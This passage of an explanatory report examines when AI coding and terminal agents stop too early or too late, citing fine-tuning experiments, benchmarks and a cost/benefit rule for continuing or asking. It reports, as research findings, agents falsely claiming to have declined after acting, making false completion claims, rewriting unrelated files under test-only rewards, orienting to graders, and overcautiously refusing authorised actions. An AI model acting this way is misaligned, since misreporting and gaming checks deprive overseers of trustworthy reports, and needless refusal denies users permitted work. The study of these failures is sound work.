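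An experiment on a much smaller model isolates the effect of the examples better. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 59,407 example runs of command-line work. They kept only about the first 4,000 tokens of each run for one copy, and about the first 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 for the others, and changed nothing else. Each copy then attempted every task in Terminal-Bench eight times.

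| Tokens kept from each example | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 10.2 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 21.7 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 35.4 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 50.8 |

This is close to a direct test of whether short example runs teach an agent to stop early. Cutting a run at 4,000 tokens removes its ending, so the only complete runs the first copy was trained on were short. Its training also included little of what an agent does after something goes wrong. Dang and colleagues describe this copy as tending to act, hit a failure and stop. In a web-scraping task, it never recovered after encountering the bug it was meant to fix, and sometimes treated the bug as acceptable.

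Copies trained on longer examples recovered from failure more often. One task asked the agent to modernise an old Fortran program, whose build always fails at first. The copy trained on the shortest examples succeeded in two of eight attempts, and the copy trained on the longest succeeded in seven. The copies trained on examples of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens never cracked the password to one archive, while those trained on longer examples cracked it four and five times, after about 30 passes on average.

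The result supports the view that fine-tuning data limits how long an agent works. However, Dang and colleagues infer early quitting from success rates and individual runs, and a lower success rate could also mean that the model had not learned the later steps. The model is also far weaker than the commercial agents that users complain about.

Lengthening the training examples eventually stopped helping, but training in two stages improved results further. A copy trained first on 8,000 tokens and then on selected later parts of the runs reached 126 successes, compared with 110 for a copy that saw 16,000 tokens from the start. Most of the gain came from the two-stage schedule rather than the selection, since a two-stage copy trained on all the later parts reached 123. The two-stage copies also had two extra rounds of training, which may have helped.

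Fu similarly reports, from experience with larger coding agents, that better fine-tuning data or a crude forced loop can reduce early stopping a lot, but gives no figures. Better examples could help even if poor examples didn't cause the problem, since they could also override a habit learned from a reward.

### Hours worked and work completed

Developers of commercial agents usually describe long-horizon training by how long the model can work. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced a coding model trained to work across compactions, which the company called its first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". In such training, the model continues working after a compaction, so it has less reason to treat a filling context window as the end of the job.

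OpenAI observed the model working for more than 24 hours in internal tests, but The Decoder noted that the company did not describe the tasks. The benchmark results give a better idea of how often the model finishes.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1-Codex, high effort | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.7% | 77.9% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid freelance coding jobs) | 66.3% | 79.9% |
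| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.8% | 58.1% |

These are clear gains, though some may come from the higher effort setting. The model still failed about four in ten terminal tasks. A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported that compaction had further improved GPT-5.2-Codex's performance on long tasks.

A 24-hour run is a record, so it is little evidence of how often a model stops too soon. The Decoder compared OpenAI's statement with Anthropic's earlier ones about Claude Sonnet 4.5 working for extended periods. Sonnet 4.5 also wrapped up early in Cognition's agent when it estimated that its context was running out. A model can have a few very long runs and still stop early in many others.

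Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) contains a similar report about Claude Fable 5. Before going to bed, Silas Alberti of Cognition asked the model to keep working until he woke up. It worked for eight hours and made real progress, which shows what the model can do when asked to persist. He said earlier agents had stayed on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour" and, when investigating faults, would settle on the first plausible cause and stop. On the hardest part of Cognition's own coding benchmark, Fable 5 scored about 30%, compared with about 10% for the previous Opus model.

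More passes also do not guarantee more finished work. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Kimi K2 averaged 275 passes per software library and passed 22.7% of the tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 182 and passed 39.9%. In *DeskCraft* (2026), which tests agents on desktop software with a limit of 300 steps, the later Kimi K2.6 had completed 34.3% of the tasks by step 100 and 35.7% by step 181, and it completed no more after step 200.

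### Persistence that does harm

Training can also make an agent work for too long. The copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 16,000-token examples was better at repairing failures but sometimes kept working on a solution that was already good. In the web-scraping task, it often produced a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then corrected it repeatedly or broke the script. It succeeded in five of eight attempts, while the copy trained on 8,000-token examples succeeded in all eight. On a task in the text editor Vim, the longer-trained copy averaged 23 passes instead of 13 and succeeded three times instead of five. With eight attempts per task, a difference of two successes could be chance, but successful runs across all tasks also grew longer, from 10.8 passes with 12,000-token examples to 12.7 with 16,000.

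Reinforcement learning can have the same result. In experiments with a smaller model of 27 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues found that rewarding agents for each successful test could make them prolong their attempts until the number of passes grew uncontrollably. In one version, a length penalty made this worse, and attempts grew past 50 passes. The large T1 model, which the team trained without a length penalty, did not have this problem.

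Longer attempts can also mean that something has broken. In another of the team's runs, mismatched settings caused 98.3% of full summaries of the history to fail during compaction. Agents lost track of what they had done and repeated it, and the average attempt grew from 22 passes to 30. A developer who looked only at attempt length might have mistaken this for persistence.

Rewards usually give an agent no reason to give up on a hopeless task. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes the problem for models that reason about questions. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model with a 1% chance of being right still gains by guessing. The proposed remedy scores a wrong answer at −1 and an admission of failure at 0. With probability p of being right, an attempt is then worth

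p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so answering pays only when p is above 50%. Changing the reward is not enough, because models trained to be helpful hardly ever refuse and so rarely discover that refusing scores better. The researchers therefore take failed attempts, replace the wrong answer with an admission of failure, and add these to the training.

Some agents keep working without making progress. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents that share a computer with others, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the 20-step limit in 89.2% of rounds. Doubling the limit raised its success rate from 3% to 13%, but it still reached the limit in 44.1% of rounds and spent many of the extra steps rereading files and repeating commands. Stopping well before the limit was better in this test. Claude Opus 5 reached the 20-step limit in 0.5% of rounds and gained only 1.8 points from the doubling.

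Rewarding agents for finishing can also encourage actions that nobody requested. T1 rewards only passing tests, so an agent that rewrites unrelated files loses no reward unless a test catches it. The tests ran inside the environment that the agent controlled, so Yang and colleagues guarded against cheating mainly by removing tasks that agents could pass without doing the work. Rewards of this kind may also strengthen an agent's orientation to its grader, which grew during the o3 training run that Højmark and colleagues studied. Such an agent would keep working only as long as it expected a grader to notice the difference.

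### Early stops in late 2026

The newest models still stop early, even though developers have trained models for long runs since at least 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI say their models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can still end a turn by offering to continue or waiting for confirmation. Neither company has published how often its models stopped early before and after long-horizon training, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

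There is much stronger evidence that long-horizon reinforcement learning lengthens runs than that it teaches models to judge when the work is complete. *KLong* and T1 both worked longer and scored higher after training, and the agents Alberti used before could not have managed his eight-hour run. Judgment of completion seems to improve more slowly, since most completion claims in the October 2026 version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* were still false. A reward given only at the end of an episode indicates that the attempt failed, but not that it failed because the model stopped too soon.

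## When stopping is the right decision

Training that lengthens runs can make an agent keep working after it should have stopped. Whether a particular stop is premature depends on what more work would probably have achieved, what resources it would have used, and whether there was an open question that only the user could settle.

### A rule for continuing, asking and stopping

An agent should continue when the expected value of further work is greater than its cost and risk. Let V be the value of finishing the remaining work, p the chance that the agent will finish it, c the cost of trying and R the damage to be expected from trying. Continuing is worthwhile when

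p × V > c + R.

Asking the user is a separate decision. Let w be the chance that the user's answer would change what the agent does, L the loss from going ahead wrongly, and D the cost of asking, which includes both the interruption and the delay. Asking is better than going ahead when

w × L > D.

The agent that has edited 12 of 40 files has 28 left. If the developer would need two minutes to edit each one by hand, finishing them all is worth 56 minutes of the developer's time. With a 95% chance of success, continuing is worth about 53 minutes on average. The computing might cost the equivalent of three minutes, so the agent should clearly continue.

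Suppose the developer also asked the agent to clear up anything left under the old name. The agent finds a database table with that name. The table seems unused and has no backup, so deleting it, unlike editing files, can't be undone.

| | Edit the other 28 files | Delete the table |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the developer would object (w) | 1% | 2% |
| Loss from going ahead wrongly (L) | 40 minutes | 3,000 minutes |
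| Expected loss that asking avoids (w × L) | 0.4 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Cost of asking, developer at the keyboard (D) | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Cost of asking, developer away overnight (D) | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |

Asking about the table is worthwhile even overnight, but asking about the files isn't, even when the developer is present. Waiting until morning for an answer about the table does little harm, because the agent can finish the files first and the table is unused. Overnight, the agent should ask about the files only if the chance of an objection is above 50% (20/40), and about the table if it is above 0.17% (5/3,000).

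The agent may also have a better option than asking. Making a backup would make the deletion reversible and cut the loss to perhaps 30 minutes. Alternatively, the agent could search for programs that read the table. If that lowered the chance of an objection to 0.1%, the expected loss would be three minutes. The rule would still favour asking a developer at the keyboard, which loses one minute, but overnight, when asking loses five, it would favour deleting the table without asking. A developer may still prefer a fixed ban on unapproved deletions, because the 0.1% is the agent's own estimate and agents often misjudge their work.

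The rule also covers giving up on part of a job. If three attempts at one file have failed and a fourth has a 10% chance of saving the developer two minutes, the fourth would save 0.2 minutes on average and may well take longer than that. The agent should leave that file and go on to the next. *Knowing When to Quit* applies a similar rule to reasoning about maths problems. A small "confidence meter" estimates the chance of success from the model's internal state at each step, and the model quits when the estimate falls below a set threshold. On the hardest problems, this nearly doubled accuracy among the answers the model gave. The researchers prove that the rule beats stopping after a fixed time, though it is optimal only under idealised assumptions.

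### Accepted grounds for stopping

Applied to ordinary work, the rule gives six grounds for ending a turn:

- The task is complete, and the agent has checked it in a way that would have exposed missing work, such as searching all the files for the old name.
- The agent needs something only the user has, such as a password or a choice between two designs. Information that the agent could look up does not count.
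- The next step is destructive, and the user has not approved it.
- The job has turned into a different one. For example, the rename might break programs that other companies have built on the function.
- The task is impossible with the tools and permissions available.
- The agent has spent the budget that the user or developer set. It should keep enough in reserve to report where the work stands.

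The prompt that Anthropic recommends for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the first four but not an impossible task. It allows the model to end its turn only when the task is complete or the model needs input that only the user can provide. Read literally, this gives an agent with an impossible task no permitted way to stop, although the agent could treat the obstacle as a question for the user. The prompt also tells the model not to stop because the session is long, which is different from stopping at a budget that somebody has set.

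An agent can mistake an inconvenient task for an impossible one. Under the instructions for judging runs in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), a stop is correct only if the agent identified an unavoidable obstacle and no permitted step remained. A missing record does not justify stopping if the task calls for creating one and the agent has a tool for it. The agent should also finish every step that is still safe before it reports the obstacle.

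OpenAI's published rules are closer to the formula for asking. Its Model Spec has told models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Both documents leave the model to judge when to ask.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists as faults both checking in more than necessary on simple agent tasks and taking an action that could cause severe or irreversible harm, "even if asked to do so". The second goes further than the formula, which assumes that the user bears the loss. If a deletion would destroy other people's records, the user's approval is not enough to justify it.

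Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, sort the reasons for a pause into three gaps. A specification gap is a missing detail that the next tool call requires. An authority gap is a high-impact step that the user has not explicitly approved. A verification gap, which developers' lists tend to leave out, means the agent cannot confirm something it needs to know, such as whether its last command worked. As a remedy, they propose one limited check, after which the agent either continues or hands the problem to a person.

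### Four hard cases

Suppose the agent has edited all 40 files and one test still fails, but the test may be wrong. If it fails because it calls the function by its old name, updating it is part of the rename. Otherwise the agent can run the test on the original code. If it fails there too, the fault is older than the rename. Anthropic advises reporting such faults rather than fixing them, unless the requested change cannot work without the fix. If the test passes there, the rename probably broke something, and the agent should keep working. An agent that still suspects the test should leave it failing and explain why. Loosening the test would be easy to reverse, but the developer uses it to judge the work and might never notice the change.

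In another run, the agent has edited 36 of 40 files and lacks permission to edit the other four, which belong to another team. Anthropic's rule is to complete everything else and report what is missing. This works if the 36 edits are useful alone. But a program that uses the new name in 36 files and the old one in four may not run at all, so a partial change can be worse than none. In that case, the agent should keep its edits on a separate copy of the project, ready to merge once the other team agrees. It could have avoided the problem by checking its access to all 40 files before editing the first.

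An ambiguous request is harder to handle when the user is asleep. Suppose two functions share the old name, and the agent is 70% sure it has chosen the one the developer meant. If a mistake would waste 40 minutes, the expected loss from going ahead is 12 minutes. Waiting would lose 20, so the agent should proceed and state its assumption. If the developer might release the result without noticing, a mistake could waste 300 minutes, and the expected loss rises to 90. The agent can often bring that back down by working on a separate copy and putting the assumption at the top of its report. Anthropic advises Fable 5.1 to choose the reading that the wording and nearby code best support, and not to build the others as well.

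In the remaining case, the agent stops early and says so honestly, as in "I updated 12 of 40 files and stopped because the session was getting long." This message saves the developer from releasing a broken program, but it is still a partial handback, because a long session is not one of the six grounds. If the developer had set a budget and the agent had used it up, a similar message would be the right way to finish.

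Developers ask for this kind of honesty. In the constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to make clear when it is helping only in part and not to imply that a weaker result is its best, though Claude may keep its reasons to itself. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec in August 2026. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian go further and want an agent handing over work to report what it tried, which condition it could not meet and what the person now has to decide. For the four locked files, that means naming the files, the team and the permission needed.

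### How often agents recognise a reason to stop

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents notice such reasons. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs in a single detail that makes going ahead wrong, and there the agent should refuse or ask. The details fall into eight types:

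- Visible before the agent starts: a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, high stakes or insufficient tools.
- Visible only during the work: a failed tool, conflicting evidence or a new risk.

An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. If an agent ignores the details and acts at random with probability a, it passes a × (1 − a) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

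Seventeen models available by May 2026 had overall scores between 33.0% and 59.5%. On average, they correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of the tasks they should not have. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on tasks it should not have carried out, with 79.0% against 76.5% on the others. It tied for the best overall score with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 90.5% on tasks it should have carried out but only 65.4% on tasks it should not have.

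Agents noticed most often that they lacked the right tools (67% of pairs) and least often that evidence conflicted (28%). They were no more careful when the task would change something than when it required only a report. Among pairs where a model had carried out the ordinary task correctly, it correctly held back on 57.2% of the tasks that change something and 58.6% of the others. An agent following the rule above would have been more cautious with the first group, since mistakes there usually do more harm.

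Agents also sometimes recognized too late that they should stop. In the tasks where the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already received a tool result showing that reason. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents took the forbidden action but told the user that they had declined. These failures were the most dangerous because the user would have no reason to look for damage.

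In another 17.8% of those runs, the agent did no harm but did not say that it was holding back. Liu and colleagues count these as failures because a silent halt looks like a crash. Scoring them as partly correct barely changed the models' ranking.

Language models generated all the tasks, though three human reviewers each judged 94% to 98% of a sample to be well designed. Each model attempted each task once, and newer models may do better.

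### Measuring stops that come too early or too late

A benchmark can also measure how far a stop was from the right moment. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* for four open models on text simulations of household chores, science experiments and games. The agents normally had up to 40 steps, and the researchers tested two ways to let them stop sooner. One was an instruction saying that they could exit, and the other was a second call to the same model after every step to judge whether the agent was finished or stuck.

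They introduced two metrics. The first, for a run that fails, is

redundancy steps = total steps − the step at which the agent last reached a new subgoal.

If no subgoal was reached, every step counts as redundant, and a successful run scores zero. The second compares runs with and without the option to exit:

progress degradation = max(progress without early exit − progress with early exit, 0).

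If each of the 40 files is a subgoal, an agent that finishes file 12 at step 60 and then works until step 110 without finishing another has 50 redundancy steps. If an agent exits after file 12 but would otherwise have reached file 30, its progress falls from 75% to 30%, a progress degradation of 45 points. Redundancy steps measure wasted effort and progress degradation measures lost value, the two sides of the rule.

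The table shows what happened when the second call decided whether to stop.

| Model and task | Early exit | Success | Average steps | Redundancy steps | Progress degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, household chores | No | 76.1% | 19.0 | 2.3 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B, household chores | Yes | 70.2% | 13.4 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, moving around a grid | No | 41.1% | 27.1 | 8.2 | – |
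| Llama 3.1 8B, moving around a grid | Yes | 16.1% | 6.6 | 1.6 | 30.5 |

Most of the steps the smaller model saved came from giving up on tasks it could have finished. A developer who measured only redundancy would have considered this a success.

The progress degradation metric can make chance differences between runs look like harm, because it counts runs that did worse but not runs that did better. With both ways of exiting combined, the 70B model's average progress on household chores rose from 81.1% to 84.0%, yet its measured degradation was still 5.8 points.

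Stopping helped most when the agent could hand over its work. Lu and colleagues let a weaker model exit when it seemed stuck and gave its remaining steps to a stronger one, which raised the success rate by more than 10% within the same 40-step limit. These small models are now old, but the principle also applies to a coding agent that returns a blocked job while the developer still has time to deal with it.

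### Acting after the work is done

An agent can also fail to notice that it has finished, which Bi and colleagues call a "termination miss" in their list of agent failures. Chen and colleagues measured this in simulated homes, where the agent saw only camera images, received no signal that an action had worked, and had to end with a report on the state of the home. They scored separately whether the agent had achieved the goal and whether it had also reported this correctly.

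Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of 1,000 episodes. Doubao both achieved the goal and correctly reported it in 37.1% of episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. InternVL often kept acting after it had reached the goal, until it ran out of steps. Telling agents whether each action had worked helped most of them do the task, but it did not fix the reports of models that were already poor at judging when they had finished.

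*Are We There Yet?* (2026), which studied agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, describes one that should have stopped after creating the Excel sheet it had been asked for. It did not signal that it was done and kept adding sheets. Failures to stop properly, including stopping too early and repeating an action, accounted for 19.1% of the attempts that completed only part of a task.

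Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, identified 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts and asked 73 experienced users about them. One of the failures these users had met most often was an agent using time and computing power without making progress, and researchers had studied it the least.

Sometimes the work is already done when the agent begins. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, took 200 real bug reports and applied the correct fix before giving them to agents, so the right response was to leave the code unchanged. Five models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, sometimes even after finding that the bug was gone.

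The wording of the request mattered a great deal. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the fixed code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

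Asking for a check did not help until the instruction also listed making no changes as an acceptable result. But that fuller instruction did harm when the existing fix was wrong. Given only the bug report, the two models wrongly left such code unchanged in 70.7% and 77.3% of cases. With the fuller instruction, those rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The instruction made the agents more willing to stop but no better at telling finished code from broken code. More reasoning made no significant difference.

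The problem looks milder in ordinary coding. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 runs that had solved their tasks and found that about 11% of the code units in an agent's patch were unnecessary. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of 18 models left less unnecessary code than the human developers had. The agents wrote the unnecessary code while building and revising the fix, so much of it was not added after the work was done.

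### Why completion scores reward agents that never stop

A benchmark that counts only completed tasks encourages guessing, as does a training reward that doesn't penalize wrong answers. An agent that guesses a detail only the user knows will sometimes earn credit, while one that asks earns none. The score also leaves out any damage a wrong guess does.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this incentive "compliance bias" and find it in several benchmarks. AgentBench's database tasks compare the final table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guessed a record's number scores the same as one that checked it. In WebArena, extra checks use up a limited number of steps. They also cite a finding that current web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

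A model trained on tasks scored this way may also learn to favour action. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this is why agents edit code that already works, since the reinforcement-learning tasks they know of nearly always require a change. Completion scores do not always favour action, though. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, more than GPT-4o.

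A fairer benchmark pairs each task where an agent should stop with one where it should continue. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian did this on a small scale, with 120 simulated scenarios in which the agent should pause and 24 in which the user had authorised the action. They tested each model with no special instructions, with a prompt about when to pause, and with software that checked every tool call before it ran. The software looked for missing details, confirmed the state of the system and used a separate model to judge whether the user had approved the step.

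| Model | Safeguard | Paused when it should | Acted when authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | Software check | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 61.7% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software check | 90.0% | 79.2% |

The prompt made GPT-4o much safer, but the model then carried out only one of the 24 authorised actions. Measuring only safety would have missed this problem, and measuring only completion would have missed the hazardous actions GPT-4o took without the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 held back from most authorised actions even without special instructions, which is the opposite of a bias towards compliance and resembles the needless check-ins that users complain about. Each of the 24 authorised scenarios is worth about four percentage points, so small differences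 mean little. The software check produced much larger gains, but it combined three safeguards, so the results do not show how much each one contributed.
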